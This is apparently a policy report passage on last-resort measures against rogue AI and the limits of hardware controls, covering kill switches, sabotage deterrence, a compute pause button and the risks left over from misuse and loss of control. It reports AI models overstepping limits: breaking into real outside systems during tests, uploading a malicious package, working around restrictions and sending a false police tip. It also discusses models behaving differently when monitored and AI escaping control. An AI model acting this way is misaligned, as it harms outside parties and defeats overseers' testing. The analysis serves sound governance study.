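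Using software against a rogue AI might do less damage than shutting down or destroying data centers. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Both ideas are speculative. If people still controlled enough data centers, they could give the hunter/killer AI an important advantage by running it on whole data centers while the rogue AI had to find chips wherever it could. But a hunter/killer AI with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might also escape human control.

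Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, though software seems somewhat more promising than the others. Governments should plan joint responses before a crisis and, above all, prevent one. The study is preliminary and rests on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet, but its pessimistic conclusion seems right. Each measure is justified only against a very dangerous AI, and such an AI would probably be best able to get around it.

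### What governments and companies have prepared

Most of the shutdown mechanisms that exist in late 2026 belong to companies. Besides OpenAI's 30-minute rule, Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce company MuleSoft. It lets a customer stop one request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that agents need. This should work well for a business whose software has gone wrong, but it can't stop a model that someone has copied to a server elsewhere.

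In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the federal government shut down rogue AI models in an emergency (Scroxton, 2026, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*). According to DW, the affected company would disable or slow down its own systems, and there would be no physical switch. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, argues for the bill and also describes a proposal with a seven-day deadline for reporting incidents to a federal department. That deadline is too long to help stop an incident that is spreading, though it is reasonable for learning lessons afterwards.

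In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. He then appointed a panel of experts, and in November he released recommendations that would let state officials order an immediate shutdown of AI systems they considered dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. Most of the machines that matter are in the United States, so a British switch would reach few of them.

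These plans leave a lot undecided. Frazier finds it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified (*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, 2026). Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji list what an official would need to know in an emergency: where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who controls that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked (*AI Kill Switches*, 2026). Colgan and colleagues think current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision.

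Some critics think a mandatory switch would do more harm than good (Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, 2026). A switch that can turn off many systems at once is a good target for an attacker. The risk is much smaller if each switch affects one company or one building.

Gruetzemacher would start with automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. They suit accidents in which many AI systems interact too quickly for people to follow, and companies could install them now with little political difficulty. A breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. Against a hostile AI, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate steps that stay in force until people have checked that the danger is over.

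### Enforcing a treaty with airstrikes

A government can shut down data centers in its own territory, though it may first have to pass a law allowing this. It has no such power over data centers in a country that refuses to cooperate. In a March 2023 essay for *Time* magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that governments should stop large training runs everywhere and indefinitely. He wanted them to track all AI chips sold and cap training compute, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside an international agreement built a forbidden cluster, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike. He would accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He later stressed that he was proposing that states enforce an agreement, and that he did not endorse violence by individuals.

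Whether this makes sense depends heavily on how dangerous the training run is. Suppose it has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, a strike would prevent that with probability *q*, and the strike has a chance *r* of starting a nuclear war. If both outcomes are equally bad, the strike lowers the overall risk only if, roughly,

*pq* > *r*

If *p* is 5% and *q* is 50%, the strike is worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear war is below 2.5%. If *p* is 90%, it could be worthwhile even if that chance is 40%. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so the conclusion follows fairly easily. A government that puts the danger at a few percent would need to be very confident that the other side wouldn't escalate to justify a strike.

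Supporters can reply that a credible threat would rarely have to be carried out, and that every country would know in advance from the treaty what would provoke a strike. But the threat is credible mainly against weak states. It's hard to believe that any country would bomb a data center in China or the United States to enforce a limit on training.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggests that rival states might deter each other without such a treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that believed a rival was close to AI dominance would have strong reasons to sabotage the rival's project. It might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil the training, then attack the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the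 data center. Since each side knows the other can do this, each should be deterred from racing ahead.

The three deny advocating attacks. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and proposing ways to keep it stable. Their reason for expecting it is that states already have the means and motive to attack. Barnett and Scher consider much the same arrangement, which they call "Threat of Sabotage".

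Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has no obvious red line. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a satellite can't distinguish a training run that will produce superintelligence from one that will produce a better chatbot. A state might strike too early, over an ordinary commercial project, or wait until it was too late. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree on which projects are destabilizing and to allow inspections. That would help a lot, but rivals who could agree on this would already have settled much of what a treaty requires.

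Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 16 days, so a rival might have only a couple of weeks to discover, understand and respond to a dangerous training run of that size. Once the training is over, destroying the building no longer destroys the model. A single strike also wouldn't reduce the supply of chips for long, because the world is adding something like 30 million H100e in 2026, or about one Colossus 2's worth every two weeks.

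A state that expected sabotage could hide its data centers, put them underground or divide the work among many sites. Supporters of MAIM can answer that these precautions also slow the project, since scattered training wastes much of the compute and secret construction is expensive. That reply is fair for frontier training but weaker for running a finished model, because that work can be divided among small sites with little waste or expense.

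The most serious worry is escalation between nuclear powers. The victim of a cyberattack might not know who was responsible, or might take an attack on a power supply as the start of a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to limit this risk by making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centers far from cities. Cyberattacks also allow a limited response, and states already carry them out against one another without going to war. But the United States has more to lose than China, because it has far more AI compute and an exchange of attacks that ruined data centers on both sides would shrink its lead. China might therefore be more willing to start such an exchange, and the United States more willing to threaten a harsher response.

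Deterrence could help most when one large, visible project is racing openly. It offers little protection against a misaligned system that nobody has recognized as dangerous, and none against a small group misusing a model that is already public.

### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

In a wartime attack on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, citing the Uptime Institute, calls this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reported that Amazon at first said only that "objects" had hit a data center.

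After Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers, emergency crews cut all power to one burning site in the Emirates, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage, according to Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted*. About 60 of Amazon's services had problems. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that customers lost banking, payments, ride-sharing and food delivery. Amazon divides its cloud region in the Emirates into three zones meant to back one another up. The attack disabled two at once, which defeated the usual recovery plans, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

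It's less clear how long the outage lasted. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported on March 3 that Amazon expected a prolonged recovery. According to *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain*, interruptions continued in both countries for at least ten days. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported that Amazon's status page still listed services in Bahrain as "disrupted" on March 24, but that the company hadn't updated that entry since March 3. There were also reports of a second disruption in Bahrain that month, linked to drone activity.

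The attack shows that ordinary drones can put a large data center out of action for days and probably weeks, so a state doesn't need nuclear weapons or a very advanced air force to do it. The crews who cut the power also showed that people on site can shut a data center down quickly when nobody objects.

But the strikes are weak evidence about escalation between nuclear powers. Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel, and it hit buildings in two smaller countries that have no nuclear weapons. Its Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because work for the American military was hosted there. Iran wasn't trying to stop a training run or an escaped AI. Amazon's data centers elsewhere kept working, and an AI with copies there would have survived. Civilians suffered much of the harm, as they would in most attacks on a shared cloud.

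### Buterin's pause button

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, without bombing AI hardware. He argued, in a passage quoted in Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a global soft pause button*, that a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He regarded the pause as a fallback in case making companies legally liable for harm proved too weak.

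Each piece of industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that kept it running only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The same approval would work for every machine in the world, so nobody could stop one country's data centers while keeping another's running. This would answer part of China's objection to chips with an American off switch. But any one of the three bodies could stop nearly all AI work by refusing to sign, and a technical failure at one of them could do the same.

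A 90% cut is possible only if at least 90% of the world's compute has the trusted chip. If every new machine included one starting today and sales kept growing at their current rate, the share would reach 90% after two and a half years and 99% after five. But engineers would first have to design a tamper-resistant chip, so the button couldn't be ready before about 2030 even if work began immediately.

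The cut would also leave a lot of hardware running. One percent of today's stock is about 500,000 H100e, enough to run about 2.5 million copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Buterin's pause could slow a race and give people time to prepare, but it wouldn't reliably stop a system that had already escaped.

One critic called the plan naive because it would need military enforcement, which the critic was sure would never come. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting and replied that nearly every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult. That is true, but the critic has a point about enforcement. A country that removed the trusted chips from its machines could keep running them while everyone else stopped. The other countries would then have to either end the pause or threaten the kind of attack the pause was meant to avoid.

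## Which dangers remain when hardware is controlled

Governments would need drastic last resorts less often if ordinary hardware controls worked. But even if they did, and nobody evaded them on a large scale, some dangers would remain. Which dangers remain would depend on the kind of control.

"Export controls" here means the American rules in force in December 2026, including the new one on renting chips abroad. National licensing, which doesn't exist yet, would require approval for any cluster in the United States with more than 10,000 H100 equivalents, and would require developers to test the models they train there. An international cap would, like MIRI's draft agreement, ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

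| Route | Export controls | National licensing | International cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of public models | Almost no effect, because anyone can rent a server | Almost no effect, because a single server needs no license | Little effect, because 16 unmonitored chips can run some of the best open models |
| Misuse that needs a stronger model | A delay of months, because Chinese developers of open models have fewer chips | Some delay, because a license could stop American developers from publishing weights, but not Chinese ones | A delay of years, because nobody could train the model until algorithms improved |
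| Loss of control | Almost no effect, because the leading developers are American | Lower risk, if tests reveal dangerous behavior and someone acts on the results | Much lower risk, because nobody could train far more capable systems, though existing ones would keep running |
| Rivalry between states | Uncertain, because the controls slow China but also give it a reason to hurry | Uncertain, because American developers would take more care but might fear losing their lead | Lower risk, as long as each side believes the other is complying |

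### Misuse of models that anyone can download

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers have adopted software for directing AI agents that security teams first built to test their own defenses. Attacks have become cheaper largely because people can combine this software with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to closed ones. Hackers also used open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

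Running an open-weight model takes very little hardware. GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, it takes up half the fast memory of a server with eight H100 chips. Renting that server costs $12 to $24 an hour, or $1.50 to $3 per chip.

Even MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would allow much larger models. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. It would just fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory on 16 H100s. At a tenth of their peak speed, those chips would have enough computing power to run nearly 600 copies at 50 tokens a second each, but the small amount of memory left over would probably keep the number lower.

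Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier, though neither finished the attack. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results probably overstate what the models could do against a well-run company.

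Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that the open model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. This was a controlled experiment, but almost any criminal could afford that amount.

A company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse and close accounts. If it publishes the model's weights, it permanently gives up both options, and users can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Even without such training, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

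The harm so far is serious but far from catastrophic. According to the NCSC, the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and the agents are easy to detect because they generate so much activity. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders his earlier views after a wave of critical software flaws in October. He takes reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now fixing the flaws.

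The attacks increased quickly, though. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC had observed a marked rise. The absence of a rise in attacks soon after a model's release is therefore weak evidence that the model is harmless.

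None of the three kinds of control would make this danger much smaller or delay it. Patching software would help, and closed-model companies could do more to stop people from reselling access.

### Harms that still need frontier compute

Older models still can't carry out some attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get the same result, but someone who stole the weights or downloaded an equally capable open model might.

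That open model may be released soon. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between the day a closed model first reached a given score on a general index and the day the weights of a model with the same score became public. The lag was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 175 days for Ergo. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so the lag hasn't shrunk steadily.

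AISI estimates that open models lag four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026, so an open model could match it in the first few months of 2027 if the lag stays the same. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

Export controls might lengthen that wait by several months. National licensing could make American companies hold back dangerous weights, but Z.ai and Moonshot would still decide for themselves whether to release theirs. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of the full GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, so a Chinese developer may sometimes choose caution, but no American license could require it. Licensing would also leave smaller American developers able to train large models, since 10,000 H100s could repeat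 the training of Llama 3.1 405B in a few months.

An international cap would do much more against this kind of misuse, because no developer could lawfully train an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra until better algorithms had brought the required compute under the cap. This would delay the misuse by years, provided that nobody published or stole the weights of existing closed models.

Large-scale attacks also require hardware, because every copy of a model needs chips to run. A criminal with one server can attack some hospitals, but attacking thousands of well-defended organizations at once would take a lot of computing, which a cloud company might notice. A network that shared the work among volunteers' machines could remove that obstacle, and Kryś and colleagues note that developers are already working on one.

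### Small models for biology

Biological design models predict or generate proteins, genes and other biological sequences. According to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, some of these tools could make deadlier attacks possible than anyone can carry out now, whereas a chatbot might help a less skilled person do something experts can already do.

Training compute strongly predicts what a chatbot can do, but GovAI considers it an open question whether the same is true of biological tools. Experts suspect that data limits these tools more than compute does, according to *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*. Specialized models still beat much larger general ones at particular tasks. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* cites a study in which specialized models were better at predicting how active a gene will be, though further training might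 help the general models close the gap.

Evo 2, a model of DNA released in 2025, was one of the largest biological models of its time. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, so the formula for training compute gives

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is less than half a percent of what Grok 4 took. A thousand H100s could do it in about two months, and a cluster of that size wouldn't need a license. An international cap of 10²⁴ would forbid it, so the cap would already restrict the biggest biological models. The compute used for leading biological models is growing two- to fourfold a year, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. The cap wouldn't affect small models such as AlphaFold 2, which took less than a tenth of the permitted amount.

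The biggest biological AI models may not be the most dangerous. GovAI describes an experiment in which a non-expert with an AI coding agent got around Evo 2's safeguards in a single weekend. Its researchers still think the risk from Evo 2 is most likely low, partly because other public models already outperform it. But few of those models have safeguards to bypass. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds documented safeguards for only 1.4% of the biological models that aren't language models.

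Frontier compute matters in biology mainly because it is used to build general-purpose agents that can operate specialized biological tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, reports that agents can already choose and run several of these tools, which may reduce the expertise a user needs. A cap on compute would slow further progress in these agents but leave the present ones available.

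A digital design is still far from a working weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Candace S.Y., 2026) points out that the risk also depends on the user's expertise and intentions and on access to laboratories and materials. For small biological models, restricting that access would probably reduce the risk more than any control on chips.

### A dangerous model inside a licensed data center

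Loss of control is a different problem, because the dangerous system may come from a company that has followed every rule. Monitoring the company's chips wouldn't reveal whether its model stops at a restriction or works around it.

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 are good evidence that running AI on lawful compute doesn't ensure that it behaves safely. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their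 tasks recklessly.

Martin's September article reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

These incidents fall well short of a system escaping human control. The models were trying to do what the testers had asked, human mistakes gave them the opportunity, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. But the same recklessness could do much more damage in a more capable system with a harder task.

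Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less dramatic cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Usually it was working around a restriction it had met. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police marked it as spam, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

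Export controls do not address any of this. National licensing could help if the license covered how a company tests and uses its models as well as how many chips it runs. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after these incidents. A regulator could have prohibited that access from the start and required companies to report incidents promptly. Such conditions would have to apply during development, because these models did harm during tests meant to establish whether they were safe.

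A cap stops developers from training systems so capable that a single failure could be irreversible, and it works even if nobody knows how to test those systems. This is its greatest advantage over licensing, which depends on inspectors recognizing danger. But a cap adopted today would leave the Claude models in use, since MIRI's agreement lets people keep running existing models. Only people who examine a model's behavior or internal workings could find out whether it ignores restrictions or acts differently when there is no sign of monitoring.

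Inspections that test a model can miss rare dangerous behavior. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks. A thousand tests have less than a 10% chance of revealing the behavior, and it takes about 30,000 to reach 95%. A service that handled ten million tasks a day would produce it about 1,000 times a day. These odds assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which a deceptive model wouldn't do.

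An international cap would reduce and delay the danger from misaligned systems. Under licensing, the danger would depend on how good the tests are, and nobody can yet guarantee good tests for the most capable systems.

### What a verified cap would do to a race

The United States and China are talking about AI but are far from agreeing to cap chips or training. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Neither phrase commits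 either country to a cap.

A verified cap would remove the strongest reason for haste, which is each government's fear that the other is about to finish a far more capable model. Neither would then gain much by cutting short its safety tests. An incident channel is a much smaller step, but it could stop one side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack.

Militaries would keep using existing models. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included the promise. Even a written promise would be very hard to verify. The same server can run a chatbot or help choose targets, and inspectors can't tell by counting chips whether an officer studied a recommendation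 or approved it in two seconds.

Under a cap on training, the United States would still have an advantage over China because it has far more chips. Its military and companies could run many more copies of permitted models. China would therefore have a strong reason to keep building chips, and the race would move from training to deployment. That race would probably be safer, because both sides would know roughly what the systems could do, but it could still produce weapons that act too fast for people to intervene.

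Hidden sites would remain a worry too, since even a small share of the chips smuggled into China could break a low cap. How much they would trouble a government depends on how far it trusted its rival to begin with. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *p* that the rival is cheating, and that inspections would detect cheating with probability *d* and never raise a false alarm. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability falls to

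*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

| Suspicion before inspection | After a clean result, if inspectors detect half of all cheating | After a clean result, if they detect 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% |

Good inspections would nearly reassure a fairly trusting government. A very suspicious one would still put the chance that its rival was secretly training a forbidden system at 9%, or at one in three if inspections were weaker. The suspicious government might start its own secret project as insurance, and the agreement could collapse if the rival discovered it. Cheating would also bring a greater advantage than the same work would in an open race, because the cheater's competitors would not be advancing.

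The talks could make such an agreement easier by building some trust before anyone has to rely on inspections. So far they have produced only channels for communication and a few phrases, and either side would need more than that before giving up a training run.

### Smaller, later or different

Hardware control would also create a new danger, because whoever holds it might abuse it. An official who can refuse a license can favor loyal companies and punish critics, and an inspector can pass on trade secrets. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a lasting authoritarian regime as medium under an international halt and high if the United States tries to control AI alone. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing, using these controls only for risks that justify acting in advance, and regularly reviewing which hardware they cover. Those protections are sensible, but exempting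 small clusters also lets people misuse open-weight models unseen, so a government can't fully protect people from both dangers with the same rule.

Under an effective international cap, the dangers that remain are mostly smaller than the ones it prevents. A criminal with a public model can do great damage to a hospital or a bank, but probably can't permanently disempower humanity, as a misaligned superintelligence might. Pandemics are the main exception, because a small model might contribute to one and a cap would do little to prevent that. A cap would delay misuse that needs a stronger model. Rivalry between states would continue in a different and probably less dangerous form.

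Export controls achieve much less. They delay some misuse and change the balance between the United States and China, but they may not delay the systems most likely to escape control. National licensing falls between the two. It could make American developers safer within a year or two, but it would lose much of its value once foreign developers caught up.

A cap would not end the harms people see most often. Cyberattacks with open models might keep rising for years even if the cap worked as intended, and nobody would see a catastrophe that it prevented. Governments could easily conclude that the agreement had failed and abandon it.
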